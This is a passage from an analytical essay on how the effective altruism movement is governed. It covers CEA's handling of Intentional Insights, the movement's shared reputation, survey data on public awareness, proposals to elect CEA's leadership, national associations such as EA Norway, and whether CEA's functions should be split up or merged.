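After the document came out, MacAskill announced on CEA's behalf that it wanted no association with Intentional Insights. CEA barred the organization from using CEA's logos or speaking at EA Global and the regional conferences, and said it would encourage local groups not to invite it. The moderators of the movement's Facebook group stopped accepting the organization's content, though its staff could still comment. CEA was mostly exercising rights it already had over its own logos and events, but it could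 only advise the local groups.

Intentional Insights then publicly distanced itself from the movement but carried on with its work. The response ended the appearance of endorsement, which is about as much as anyone could reasonably have expected. Published evidence and several simultaneous refusals achieved this after a private request had failed.

The process was also slow and took a lot of members' time. Jeff Kaufman's first major public criticism came a little over nine months after Tsipursky's first Forum post, and one commenter estimated that members had spent hundreds of hours on the case. Some readers admired this care and thought it would discourage others from exaggerating, while others thought the community had been far too patient. One suggested appointing a small group of trusted moderators for the whole movement. Another was uncomfortable with that idea and unsure what it would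 mean to be banned from a movement of many organizations.

Intentional Insights was an easy case in some ways, because the evidence was public and the group wanted the movement's approval. A billionaire or an AI company that doesn't need a conference slot would have much less reason to listen.

### A reputation that everyone shares

The movement's reputation is a public good that nobody wants to pay to repair. It is also like a fishery that no one owns, because anyone who uses the name can damage the reputation for everyone else.

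Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (November 2026) illustrated a criticism of the whole movement with a photograph of Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda Research. Manifund, a fundraising platform, had recently hired her despite her fraud conviction and considerable opposition. The decision was Manifund's to make, but organizations that had no say in it share the bad publicity.

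Organizations can also benefit from the movement while denying that they belong to it. They might hire at EA Global, take money from the movement's donors and then tell journalists that they aren't really effective altruist groups. CEA made fun of this on April Fools' Day 2025 with a mock press release announcing that it would no longer identify with effective altruism. CEA said it would keep its staff, methods and goals, and rename its conference as a gathering of people who mysteriously all knew each other.

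According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, this post became one of the highest-scoring ever on the Forum. One job candidate, who had been reluctant to put effective altruism on her résumé, applied to CEA after reading it. The score shows that insiders recognized the behavior, though not how many organizations disown the movement. One reader responded seriously that movements often decline because some of their best leaders and communicators distance themselves after the first scandals, which makes the movement look worse and discourages possible successors.

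Each organization that drops the name can make the next more likely to do so. Suppose the public would score five organizations 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 out of 10 if it judged them separately, but gives them all the average score of 5 because they share a name. The best two would gain by dropping the name. The average for the remaining three would then fall to 3, so the next-best would gain by leaving too, and eventually only the worst would still use the name. Real organizations also get recruits and donors through the name, so many have a good reason to keep it.

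Leaving effective altruism does not always end a person's public association with it, either. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, now distances himself from the movement, but AFP's report for eNCA still described him as a key figure in its early days.

Some people who keep their distance aren't avoiding a duty. Masley (2026), in *3 thoughts on effective altruist communication*, compares effective altruism to ideas in philosophy or economics. Someone can recommend the philosopher Hilary Putnam's work without vouching for everyone else who likes it, and Masley wants to promote effective altruism on the same terms. That seems reasonable for a writer, but it is harder to justify for an organization that depends on the community for staff and money and leaves all the work of defending it to others.

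Silence can have a similar effect. Olvera (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that the public judges the movement by its loudest minority, while much of the movement stays quiet. Members who stay quiet avoid some trouble, but outsiders then hear mainly from critics and from the members with the most alarming views.

### What CEA's brand work achieved in 2025

CEA wanted to improve the movement's reputation by helping the public understand effective altruism better, building a network of spokespeople, and strengthening its own media presence.

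The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) struggled to hire communications staff. It began 2025 with one full-time communications employee and planned to have seven by the end of the year, but it hired five people, lost three and finished with three. CEA says few candidates have the right mix of skills, values and knowledge of the movement, and many organizations compete for them. The movement's damaged reputation, which CEA was hiring people to repair, also made hiring harder because it made some candidates nervous.

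CEA's social media following still grew by 15%. The small team also ran a well-received campaign of personal stories from members and advised the Shrimp Welfare Project before an appearance on *The Daily Show*. But it limited its work with spokespeople because coordinating them took too much time, and it gave up on systematically improving other organizations' communications. Those two parts of the plan most needed a central organization, whereas many groups could run a personal-stories campaign.

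Morale within the movement seems to have improved more than its public image. CEA received more requests from members to collaborate on communications than it could handle, though its other evidence for better morale was largely anecdotal.

### What the public thinks

Most Americans have no opinion of effective altruism because they have never heard of it. Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults and weighted the results to match the population. About 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said the same about "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up.

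The survey therefore asked people who claimed to understand the term to explain it. Rethink Priorities estimated that 1–2% of adults really knew of effective altruism if vague but plausible answers were counted, and about 1% or slightly less if only clear answers were. By comparison, 16% claimed to have heard of FTX, down three percentage points from 2024.

Among people who knew of the movement, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. Those who had heard of FTX rated the movement lower, which suggests that the scandal still did some harm, though these people may differ in other ways too. Respondents who didn't know of effective altruism read a short description of it, and 57% liked the idea, 36% were neutral and 7% disliked it. These responses were slightly less favorable than in 2024, with the largest drops among Republicans, older people and people with less education.

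Rethink Priorities ran the earlier survey, of 4,890 adults, from July to September 2024. *Pulse 2024* reports that only 51% of those who clearly understood the term had a positive view, and 38% had a negative one. The later figures look much better, but Rethink Priorities found no reliable change. One percent of 5,600 people is 56, and a percentage based on so few people can easily be off by more than ten points. These surveys can support CEA's conclusion that the movement's image had "at least stabilized", but not much more.

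The 2025 results also came before members of the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism in September 2026 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). That October, the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped inspire the movement, cited The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with its principles support it (Singer, 2026, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*). He gave no figures, but the claim fits those results. It provides little information about the views of the many people who may have first heard of effective altruism from its opponents.

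### Should CEA and the Forum change their names?

MacAskill suggested in 2023 that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) might change its name, to correct the impression that somebody was in charge of the movement. The current name sounds like a headquarters, so a newcomer can easily mistake CEA's opinions for the movement's, and a critic can blame CEA for things it had nothing to do with. The case for renaming the EA Forum is similar. Anyone can post there, but a reader who finds an offensive comment on "the Effective Altruism Forum" may think it represents effective altruists in general.

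After the muddle over the umbrella charity's new name in 2022, CEA would need to explain any change of its own much more clearly.

CEA has little name recognition to lose among the general public, but Rethink Priorities found that people who had attended top-ranked universities, where CEA does some of its recruiting, were more aware of effective altruism. A student who hears of effective altruism and looks it up should be able to find the people who run its conferences and courses. Trademark rights also depend on use, so if CEA abandoned its name, a less careful group might eventually be able to adopt it.

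Dropping "effective altruism" from its name would also be awkward for CEA now, because it has spent two years urging members to be open about their connection to effective altruism. The change would look like the behavior CEA made fun of in 2025. Robinson's decision to keep the name therefore makes sense for an organization that wants to lead the movement. If CEA went back to only providing services, a more modest name would suit it better.

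The Forum's name, by contrast, does not have to reflect CEA's ambitions. Still, renaming the Forum would make it harder for newcomers to find, and journalists would probably keep calling it the effective altruists' forum. A prominent notice that posts represent only the views of the people who wrote them would be an easier first step.

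## Who the central organization answers to

CEA's board, rather than the wider movement, hires the chief executive and can dismiss him. When Robinson got the job, CEA still belonged to Effective Ventures, so that organization's two boards made the decision. They unanimously accepted a hiring committee's recommendation after a search that reviewed hundreds of candidates, according to a summary of the announcement on Longterm Wiki. They already knew Robinson well because he had been running the American charity for them.

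Members of the movement don't elect the board either. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) explains that the existing trustees vote on new ones, a common arrangement among charities. Michael Plant once applied to join the board and wrote in his application that he wanted to explore making CEA more democratic. He didn't reach the first stage of the selection, and Effective Ventures told him it couldn't provide feedback. He didn't think he was an obvious choice, but the experience made him doubt that the movement's center was open to reform.

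Attending EA Global every year for ten years does not make someone a "member" in the legal sense. The members of a British company limited by guarantee are its guarantors, who can vote to remove a director, and in many charities the only guarantors are the directors themselves. Until December 2022, the only legal member of Effective Ventures' American charity was the British charity.

Charity regulators can remove a board in serious cases. The Charity Commission left Effective Ventures' trustees in place after its inquiry, but an inquiry can hurt a charity even without a penalty. The Commission's public register page *Governance Effective Ventures Foundation* carries a "regulatory alert", and Effective Ventures listed bad publicity from the inquiry among its main risks. However, regulators enforce the law and a charity's stated purposes, so they would probably act if CEA's directors misused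 its money, but not if the directors lawfully pursued a strategy that most effective altruists disliked.

Coefficient Giving can't dismiss anyone at CEA, but it can stop paying for CEA's work. One Forum user estimated in 2025 that it supplied about 80% of CEA's budget. Effective Ventures' trustees expected "ample warning" if their main donor dropped a project, so that they could shrink it in time. This dependence gives CEA a strong reason to keep its funder satisfied, but that protects members only when they and the funder want the same things.

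Members can also stop taking part. CEA needs people at its conferences and promises growth to its funder, so a boycott would hurt it. But people tend to leave one at a time and for many reasons, so CEA may never learn which of its decisions drove them away. Those who leave also stop answering its feedback surveys, which makes the remaining participants look happier.

### A voice without a vote

CEA consults people by publishing its strategy on the Forum, answering critics there, sometimes at length, and surveying people who attend its events. Robinson's opening talk at EA Global in London in 2025 tied for the second-most positive mentions in feedback of any talk or session in two years. CEA thought this seemed to reflect "sustained demand for more vocal leadership of EA". That may well be right, but people can enjoy a speech without wanting the speaker to lead them, and those who objected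 most to CEA's leadership may not have attended.

Consultation lets members try to persuade CEA's leaders, while a vote would let members overrule them. The difference matters little when a critic has spotted a simple mistake, since most managers want to fix those, but it matters more in judging whether the leaders are doing well enough to keep their jobs, because they are badly placed to judge that themselves.

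Members don't have an equal voice, either. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money for years, wrote that the Forum already served as a kind of appeals board. He said his foundation seemed reasonably responsive to it, especially to "the folks with high karma". Users earn karma when others upvote their posts, and those with more karma cast stronger votes, which gives them more influence over what other people read.

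### The case for democracy

In January 2023 about ten effective altruists published *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and funding. They called the movement's decision-making oligarchic and complained that leaders did not have to justify decisions or answer questions. Members could criticize a decision only after leaders had made it, when it was often too late to prevent harm.

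The critics' main example was MacAskill's attempt in 2022 to connect Sam Bankman-Fried with Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. Bankman-Fried had committed his wealth to effective altruism, so buying a large stake in Twitter would have used money that other projects might have received. The critics thought that one or two men should not make such a decision with little discussion, however good their intentions, and asked how a representative group of members would have voted. The example shows how much can depend on a private conversation, but it is an awkward argument for electing CEA's board, because the money was legally Bankman-Fried's and no elected board could have stopped him from spending it.

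The critics wanted members to elect leaders regularly and to be able to recall those who performed badly. They also wanted annual meetings and suggested referendums on the most consequential decisions. Staff would decide how to run their own organization, while assemblies or polls of members would settle questions that affected the whole movement. One of the critics' preferred methods was sortition, in which people chosen at random study a question and decide it together, as a jury does.

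They argued that democracy would also produce better decisions, because many people know more than a few. The mathematics supports them under certain conditions. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, independently of the others. A majority of 25 voters will be right about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters will be right only about 2% of the time.

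The critics also described effective altruists as extremely alike in background and opinion. If they were right, voters would tend to make the same mistakes, and elections would help less than the critics' argument suggests. Elections would still let members remove a leader, which I find a stronger argument for them than the claim that members would choose better strategies.

Many of the proposals came from Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had co-written a paper criticizing how the movement studies threats to humanity's survival. Her *EA Structural Reforms* separates ideas she was fairly sure of from ideas that needed more research. She was confident about protecting whistleblowers, listing every institution's funders and disclosing conflicts of interest in grants. She also wanted the movement to make funding decisions collectively within five years, after testing different voting methods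 with small pots of money. Meanwhile, random samples of members would review the decisions of an existing grant committee.

Cremer was less sure about democratizing institutions, by which she meant taking strategic, funding and hiring decisions away from their directors. *Doing EA Better* adopted nearly the same idea, with a three-year deadline, and did not mark it as one of its less certain proposals.

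One of Cremer's more confident ideas falls between consultation and elections. Once a year, all effective altruists could raise worries about the central organizations and vote on which were most pressing. A central organization would promise in advance to address the top few, but it would decide how to address them. CEA could try this without changing its legal structure.

Bob Jacobs, who used to be closely involved in the movement, renewed the criticism in an essay that a friend shared on the Forum as *How democratic is Effective Altruism really* (2025). He argued that reliance on large donors, resistance to dissent and the karma system all concentrated influence. He was not persuaded by the $120,000 that a 2022 contest awarded for criticism of effective altruism. A reader who looked through the 31 winning essays counted only four that criticized effective altruism itself.

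Some replies were impatient. One commenter thought Jacobs was repeating old proposals without explaining why people had rejected them. Another thought he should have considered that Cremer's paper got a hostile reception because it wasn't very good. A third called the earlier debate inconclusive, saying that many members had supported the ideas and that the lack of action showed only that the few people able to carry them out were unconvinced or busy. That seems fair, but the proposals' dependence on those few people also illustrates Jacobs's complaint.

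Jacobs preferred worker cooperatives, in which employees govern the organization they work for. If CEA became one, it would be easy to say who could vote, but CEA would answer to its staff, who already have more influence over it than anyone who attends its events.

### Plant's society and the international assembly

Plant wanted CEA to become a society whose members pay a fee and elect its officers. He separated central functions from central control, and reasoned that the more people depend on a service, the more of them should have a say in running it. People can ignore a small charity they dislike, but if they skip the movement's main conference, they miss the people who attend it.

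He took the American Philosophical Association as his model. As he described it, the association brings philosophers together and its members elect its leaders, but it doesn't take sides in philosophical debates or try to steer the field, and philosophers would object if it did. To attract CEA's first members, he suggested a free year of membership for anyone who had attended a conference or taken Giving What We Can's pledge.

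The plan was more limited than its critics sometimes assumed. Plant thought donors should control their own money, and he did not want members to vote on Coefficient Giving's grants or run other charities. He thought CEA did a pretty good job, but he objected that it led the movement in practice without anyone having given it the right to.

One commenter replied that the association exists to serve philosophers, so it makes sense for philosophers to run it. If its mission were to solve the greatest philosophical problems of the age, it might do better to put the best philosophers in charge. CEA's mission is more like the second one, because it says it exists to serve the world rather than the community, and it wants to steer the community. But the more CEA tries to lead its members, and not just serve them, the more reason they have to want a say in who runs it.

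Another version of the plan would work through national associations. On 30 April 2025, Joseph_Chu asked Forum users in *Debate Poll* (2025) whether some positions in the movement's leadership should be elected. James Herbert of EA Netherlands responded that members could elect the board of their national association, which would send delegates to an international assembly, and the assembly would elect CEA's board. He had earlier compared the idea to the association through which Dutch municipalities run shared services.

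Delegates would probably know more about CEA than the average voter, and national associations could check their own membership lists. But Herbert acknowledged that Britain and the United States, two of the movement's main hubs, didn't really have national organizations. Somebody would have to create them or find another way to represent effective altruists there.

Money poses a more awkward problem, because CEA would be accountable to national groups that depended on it for grants. In the year to June 2025, its Community Building Grants supported only 13 organizers of city and national groups, so a few grants might change which groups were able to send delegates. The assembly would need rules to protect the vote of any group that lost its grant, or national groups would need other donors.

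### Could members pay for it?

Membership fees would cover only a small part of CEA's costs. Herbert cited a literary society in Newcastle that charges its members £150 a year, or about $200. If CEA charged the same and attracted 10,000 members, it would raise about $2 million, but it spent $21.8 million in 2025. To cover that, each member would have to pay nearly $2,200, which would prevent many students from joining.

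An elected CEA would therefore still need large donors. One commenter pointed out that a donor who preferred someone else's conference could pay for that instead. CEA would then have to either design its programs to please the donor, which would make the elections largely pointless, or follow its members' wishes without the money to carry them out.

Plant answered that donors often support societies run by their members, and that an elected CEA might gain some donors as it lost others. He said he would be more willing to give to it himself. He also argued that if one funder's opinion can determine whether reform is possible, the movement must be very centralized. His critic agreed on this point and suggested a norm that funders should not set up rival central services against the community's wishes. No one could enforce the norm, but a funder that cares about its reputation might follow it.

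The objection also applies to some services more than others. A conference with thousands of attendees needs a large budget, but members might be able to pay the few people who keep the Forum running. Members could start by controlling the Forum's rules, since making those decisions requires independence more than a large grant.

EA Norway protected its independence another way, by paying its executive director with money its board raised from private donors. The director from 2018 to 2021 recalled that fees roughly covered the cost of the annual meeting, while most other money came from CEA. The board had agreed to return the rest of CEA's grant if it ever decided not to follow CEA's guidelines, and the separate salary meant EA Norway would still have at least one employee. The board never returned the money, but it argued openly with CEA and pushed for some changes. An elected CEA could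 do something similar by saving enough to pay its essential staff for a year.

### Who would count as a member?

Moskovitz considered Cremer's funding proposals seriously. He didn't enjoy being responsible for so much money and would have been glad to share the decisions. He explained in the discussion of *The EA community does not own its donors' money* that he gave up because he couldn't work out who should vote. He had asked Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, who later started an organization that studies governance. Rosenstein thought the only workable electorates were the residents of a particular place and everyone in the world.

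Moskovitz's main worry was that people would join just to take control of the money, and he didn't think a fee would stop them. If CEA charged $100 a year and 2,000 members usually voted, an outsider could win every seat by enrolling 2,001 supporters. That would cost about $200,000, less than 1% of what CEA spends in a year. Moskovitz cited the Sierra Club, an environmental group that he said narrowly avoided a hostile takeover in San Francisco in 2015.

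CEA could make a takeover harder by having new members wait a year before voting and by electing only part of the board at a time. Forum user Jason pointed out that ordinary clubs manage without strict membership tests. The US Chess Federation, for example, lets anyone join for a fee and doesn't worry about outsiders taking control. A church governed by its members faces a greater risk of takeover, so it might ask newcomers to attend classes, sign a statement of beliefs and meet a leader. Jason thought most effective altruists could easily qualify for membership through their Forum karma or attendance at a conference.

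Both of those tests have flaws. CEA decides who attends EA Global, so it would be choosing many of the people meant to hold it to account. Karma can be earned by a group of friends upvoting one another. Giving What We Can's pledge might work better, because another organization keeps the list and pledging takes real commitment. But it would favor people with an income over students and those who gave up well-paid jobs to work for charities.

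I think Moskovitz's objection is strong for a fund worth billions and much weaker for CEA. Few people would bother to take over a conference organizer, and the funder could stop paying if they did. EA Funds is a harder case because it distributes other people's donations. *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, the post that prompted the discussion, opposes making donors hand over control. But it says more transparency and community input would be reasonable for EA Funds, which is more of a community project than a private foundation is.

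Others questioned whether donors' money belongs entirely to the donors. A commenter from Lightcone argued that many people gave up lucrative careers to work for the movement, trusting that others would earn the money and share control over it. Lightcone, for example, pays its staff 30% less than it thinks they could earn in industry. The commenter concluded that such people have a real claim on the funds. But the commenter would divide power according to how much good each person had done, which is closer to the current system than to one vote each.

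### Would an election make CEA too powerful?

Some people who want a weaker center oppose elections because they expect elections to strengthen it. A commenter on Plant's proposal expected an elected CEA to have a stronger claim to lead, noting that kings found it easier to tax cities once the cities had representatives. Another commenter pointed out that open-source software is highly decentralized and has almost no democracy.

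An elected chief executive who wanted every group to follow the same plan could claim that the movement had voted for it, which Robinson can't do now. Plant accepted this and didn't mind, since he expected CEA to keep leading whether or not anyone elected it. CEA has since announced that it intends to lead, which makes his reply more persuasive. Members who would rather have no leader still have reason to be wary, because they might get to vote on who holds the position but not on whether it should exist.

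### People and animals without a vote

Effective altruism exists mainly to help people and animals who will never join it. Members might therefore vote for pleasant conferences and generous support for local groups while neglecting what would help someone with malaria. One commenter also worried that keen participants would vote even if they understood the movement's problems less well than its full-time staff do.

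Alexander Berger, who leads Coefficient Giving, made a deeper objection to giving the community control of grants. He argued that if people deserve a say because a decision affects them, everyone affected should have one. An effective altruist in Boston has no better claim to decide who gets mosquito nets than the people in Kenya who would sleep under them. But another participant applied the same principle to CEA and argued that its decisions do affect the community, so community members have a fair claim to influence them, even if they have no claim to decide who gets nets.

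Herbert replied that unelected leaders can also favor themselves, and that voters could at least replace elected leaders who did so. This is a good reply if members notice the problem and care about it, but they would be less likely to object to spending that also benefited them. A charity's directors have a legal duty to pursue its purposes whoever elects them, which would limit the worst abuses. One commenter suggested giving some people votes to cast on behalf of animals, as some reformers have proposed for future generations. Those representatives would have to guess what animals want, and someone would have to appoint them.

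Herbert's own biggest worry was that requiring members' approval would slow decisions. The movement's shift toward the long-term future, for example, would probably have taken much longer if members had needed to approve it. He thought this delay would have been a disaster if the shift was right, but an advantage if it was wrong.

### National associations in practice

EA Norway's members have been electing its leaders for years. Anyone aged 15 or over who supports the organization's goals can join for a small annual fee, and about 300 people have. It has the equivalent of just over three full-time staff and an annual budget of about €320,000.

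The organization's highest authority is a general assembly that meets once a year. Members get at least eight weeks' notice so they have time to draft proposals, and they receive the accounts and strategy papers at least a week ahead. At the meeting, they can debate these papers, change the organization's direction and elect a board of four to six people. The board hires and supervises a general secretary, who runs the organization. Board terms overlap so that the board always has experienced members. The assembly also elects a committee to find candidates for the next election, and two independent contacts to whom members can bring complaints, including complaints about the staff or board.

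EA Norway seems to work well. It has attracted steady funding, 125 Norwegians have taken the 10% pledge, and several former participants later got jobs at well-known organizations in the movement. This shows that a democratic group can function, but not that democracy caused its success. Jason noted that a small country may have room for only one such group, so donors might support it regardless of how it chose its board. The published description of the model also omits how many members attend the assembly, and a vote by 30 of the 300 members would be a weaker mandate than a vote by most of them.

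Julia Wise, who has worked for years on CEA's community health team, was surprised to learn how seriously Nordic groups took these meetings. Members travel to vote in person, and she heard that in Sweden they did so even during the pandemic. That limits voting to people who care, but it favors those who live nearby. She also noticed that the elected contacts for complaints often had little experience because they had been in the job for less than a year. This is a drawback for work that depends on confidential records and practice, which suggests that members should elect the people who oversee such a team rather than the team itself.

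Sweden, Denmark and Finland have similar arrangements, and a commenter listed the Czech group as another membership organization. EA Germany also has members, but its results have been less encouraging. A former co-director found that preparing for its general assembly took more work than governing other nonprofits, without members, as a board member, yet EA Germany's members contributed little to major decisions. Most of the group's programs served newcomers rather than fee-paying members. He also feared that a membership association would be hard to close even if its money could do more good elsewhere.

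A defender of the Norwegian model replied that it might work less well in Germany. Size may be part of the reason. Germany has about eight times as many people as Sweden and fifteen times as many as Norway, so members there are less likely to know one another or the candidates. An international CEA would have this problem to a greater degree. The former co-director thought democracy might work better in a city, where members meet, or in a body large enough to include many people who want to take part.

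### The Forum poll and smaller steps

The April 2025 poll can't reliably show how much support elections have. Forum account holders chose whether to vote, and people who never use the Forum or had already left the movement were unlikely to take part. The Forum's polls also show how each person voted. Will Howard explained in *DIY debate week* (2025) that the Forum's staff had dropped anonymity because they thought people would take a public vote more seriously. But someone hoping for a job at CEA might hesitate to vote publicly against its current leadership structure.

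The poll's wording was also a problem. Voters placed themselves on a scale in response to the statement "Some Positions In EA Leadership Should Be Elected". One voter pointed out that a single elected position would make the statement true, and another noted that some national leaders were already elected. Joseph_Chu agreed that a poll shouldn't decide the matter and wanted only to see whether the idea deserved more discussion.

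The comments are more useful than the votes. More commenters leaned against the statement than for it, but several of those against it objected to the details rather than the principle. They couldn't think of a suitable position, or didn't know who should choose the person to fill it. John Huang preferred sortition to an election. If 100 members each spend two hours choosing a leader, none of them learns much about the candidates. Ten members chosen at random could spend the same total time, 20 hours each, which is enough to interview the candidates properly. They could then review the winner's performance every year.

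Others suggested smaller changes. Daniel Friedrich had some sympathy for an elected ambassador who would take members' concerns to CEA's board meetings, but worried that voters would choose less carefully than an employer. *Community Polls for the Community* (2025) proposed letting Forum users elect a few independent people to the private gathering of the movement's leaders. Another commenter considered reserving some board seats for elected members, as companies in some countries do for workers.

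Reserved seats seem the most promising of these ideas for CEA. Two elected directors alongside its three current ones would see the same papers as the others and could question the chief executive directly. A hostile group that won both seats could not take over the organization, and CEA could learn from the elections how many people want to vote. But the elected directors could not dismiss the chief executive without support from at least one other director. To address that, a user called GideonF suggested letting a defined group, such as everyone who has attended two EA Global conferences or worked for certain organizations, petition for a leader's removal and carry it out by a supermajority vote.

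## Dividing CEA's functions among separate organizations

If separate organizations ran CEA's services, users could influence some of them without elections, by switching to a better provider. *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* suggested in 2023 that CEA might dissolve, at least partly, into sub-projects, because it wasn't obvious why the many different things it did should all belong together. MacAskill thought the idea needed much more work and left the decision to CEA's next chief executive, who decided against it.

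His main precedent was EA Funds, which had left CEA in 2020 and seemed to him to have done well since. EA Funds rejoined CEA two years after he wrote.

### Which functions need a single provider

Courses are probably the easiest of CEA's functions to hand over, because a student can take one organization's course and read another's newsletter without making either less useful. Other nonprofits already teach online courses. According to CEA, Jamie Harris, who leads its courses, previously ran online courses at Leaf, which works with exceptional teenagers, and at Animal Advocacy Careers.

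Some local groups are already legally separate from CEA. The Charity Commission's *Trustees EFFECTIVE ALTRUISM UK* lists five trustees for Effective Altruism UK, and Probono Australia's *Changing the Way We Think About Giving* (2026) profiles the chief executive of Effective Altruism Australia. Groups like these can exist without CEA, though many others depend on its grants.

Conferences are harder to divide, because two rival EA Globals might both be worse than one. But the organization that ran the main conference would not have to run anything else, and regional conferences already have local organizers.

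Misconduct records need to stay together, but separate programs can handle complaints about their own events. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, has its own framework for this, and the person who built that framework now works on CEA's community health team.

A function that needs a single provider doesn't necessarily need CEA to be the provider. The table treats these as separate matters.

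| Function | Does it need a single provider? | Existing alternatives | What separation would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences | No, but one large event is worth more to attendees than several small ones | Regional conferences and summits with local organizers | A new finance and contracts team, and an agreement on sharing warnings about applicants |
| Forum | Nearly, because readers and writers want to be where the others are | LessWrong, Substack, Reddit | About $600,000 a year at 2025 staffing, plus administration |
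| Local groups | No | National charities, such as those in Britain and Australia | Less shared training and less contact between groups |
| Courses | No | Leaf, Animal Advocacy Careers | Little, apart from lost referrals from CEA's website |
| Grants | No, and several funders can correct one another's mistakes | Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, Lightcone Commons (a new funding platform) | Legal checks and payments in several countries |
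| Misconduct cases | Yes for confidential records, no for handling each case | Employers, outside lawyers, contacts elected by national groups | Secure transfer of records, and an agreement with CEA about access to its events |

The costs in the last column would add up, because six organizations would pay separately for some of the same work. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* (2024) described CEA's programs as "complex and interwoven". For instance, the events and groups teams share a specialist who maintains their contact database. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism Spinout Costs* (2024) records a grant of $460,000 to Effective Ventures' British charity for CEA's departure, and a second grant to its American charity.

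### How philosophers manage

Academic philosophy, MacAskill's preferred model, shows how separate services can develop. The American Philosophical Association holds what he believed were the field's three largest conferences, which departments often use for first-round job interviews. It also used to host job advertisements, but two philosophers, David Bourget and David Chalmers, built a better job board, PhilJobs, which the association now uses. They also created PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, and PhilEvents, a calendar of conferences.

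Brian Leiter started philosophy's influential ranking of graduate programs by himself. Universities and publishers traditionally ran the journals, but two philosophers thought they could do better and started a free online one, *Philosophers' Imprint*, which became very successful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the standard reference work. None of these projects needed the association's approval, and philosophers adopted them because they were useful.

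MacAskill wanted effective altruism to be more like such a field than a club or an alliance of causes. He didn't think philosophy was the best model, and he noted that some fields have more central authority. The American Psychiatric Association, for example, defines mental disorders in a manual that clinicians widely accept. He thought effective altruism could use a few agreed definitions of that kind.

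The comparison with philosophy is less helpful on funding, because many philosophers have university salaries and can edit a journal or start a ranking without asking a grantmaker for a year's pay. Effective altruism has no equivalent of the universities, so someone who wants to build its next job board will often have to apply to Coefficient Giving. Universities also handle complaints against their own staff. Many people who attend effective altruism events are students or volunteers with no common employer, so nobody would automatically take over the community health team's cases. Philosophy is therefore a good argument for separate publications, courses and job boards, but a weaker one for breaking up everything CEA does.

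### Two rivals that got started

The Global Challenges Project set out to improve on CEA's support for student groups, and Probably Good set out to improve on 80,000 Hours' careers advice, which shows that rivals can enter both fields.

The Global Challenges Project later ran workshops, including one in Oxford on biosecurity and AI safety for which an early-career researcher requested travel funding on Manifund. Emma Abele, one of the project's founders, went on to lead METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and was on the new board of 80,000 Hours in 2025. CEA still supports student groups itself and has a program for those at top universities. A small team was evidently able to challenge CEA without hurting Abele's career, but there is little sign that it displaced CEA for long.

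More people may now want Probably Good's career advice than when it started. By May 2025, 80,000 Hours was focusing more on careers that could help AI go well, which gives people interested in malaria or factory farming more reason to seek advice elsewhere. It is unclear how many of them Probably Good has reached.

People can try either project's services without giving up the incumbent's. For example, a student can read two careers guides in an afternoon. We can't learn much from either project about whether a rival could draw people away from EA Global or the Forum, which people use mostly because of the other users.

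### The end of the umbrella

The largest experiment in separation was the breakup of Effective Ventures. Its central operations team had started with two people at CEA and soon served 80,000 Hours, EA Funds and others, according to Effective Ventures' *CEA Ops is now EV Ops*.

In December 2023, Zach announced that all the projects would leave. Many were well established by then, and he expected them to benefit from legal structures designed for their own needs. FTX's bankruptcy had also made the downsides of sharing a structure much clearer. He called the plan a significant step toward decentralizing the movement and expected it to take one to two years.

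Giving What We Can completed its departure on 31 August 2024, less than nine months after announcing it. It set up its own charities in Britain and the United States, with a Canadian one to follow. It described mostly internal benefits, such as clearer processes and governance that fitted its mission better.

80,000 Hours' *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation* also dates from December 2023, but the organization didn't leave Effective Ventures until 1 April 2025. It now consists of a nonprofit company, which runs the website, podcast, job board and advising, and a charity, which takes donations and owns the intellectual property. 80,000 Hours expected the move to give it more control over its systems and staff benefits but not to change its programs. Longview Philanthropy has also left Effective Ventures.

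These organizations still had personal ties after they became legally independent. In May 2025, the three trustees of the charity behind 80,000 Hours were CEA's chief operating officer, a lawyer at Effective Ventures who was about to join CEA, and Longview's chief operating officer. There are good reasons to choose trustees who know the work, but people who thought the connections of 2022 were too close could have objected to this board for the same reason. By November 2026, neither of the first two trustees was on CEA's published staff list.

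### EA Funds leaves CEA and comes back

CEA founded EA Funds in 2017 and ran it as part of the same project until 2020, when the two separated. Caleb and colleagues, who were not involved at the time, understand that the split was meant to give each a narrower focus. CEA had also made operational and communications mistakes with the funds and wanted to avoid repeating them.

The separation was only partial. According to a Longterm Wiki summary of CEA's December 2020 announcement, EA Funds and Giving What We Can were independent of CEA's executive director but remained under the same board and used the same operations staff. EA Funds could therefore set its own direction without building its own administration, but only as long as the umbrella organization existed.

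By 2025 EA Funds had an annual turnover of at least $10 million and two full-time employees. Most of its grantmakers were part-time contractors. It made grants in many countries, which involves complicated regulations, and it depended on Effective Ventures more than most of the other projects did. Caleb and colleagues thought EA Funds was less likely to survive alone than inside CEA, which was already hiring finance and legal staff. They also wanted grantmaking and fundraising to support CEA's plans as steward.

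The merger of July 2025 reversed the earlier choice of focus over stability. Caleb and colleagues accepted that a large new project would distract CEA. The merger also immediately affected applicants, because EA Funds paid out no new grants for two months.

They also admitted that the merger "could make it harder for projects that 'compete' with CEA" to get money, and that they might not be able to remove all bias toward CEA from the grantmaking. They promised that money donated to one fund would stay in that fund and not pay for CEA's operations. This protects donors better than CEA's competitors. Someone who wants to start a rival to EA Global can still apply to the Infrastructure Fund, which supports movement-building, but the people assessing the application would work for the organization that runs EA Global.

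### What happened to the funds

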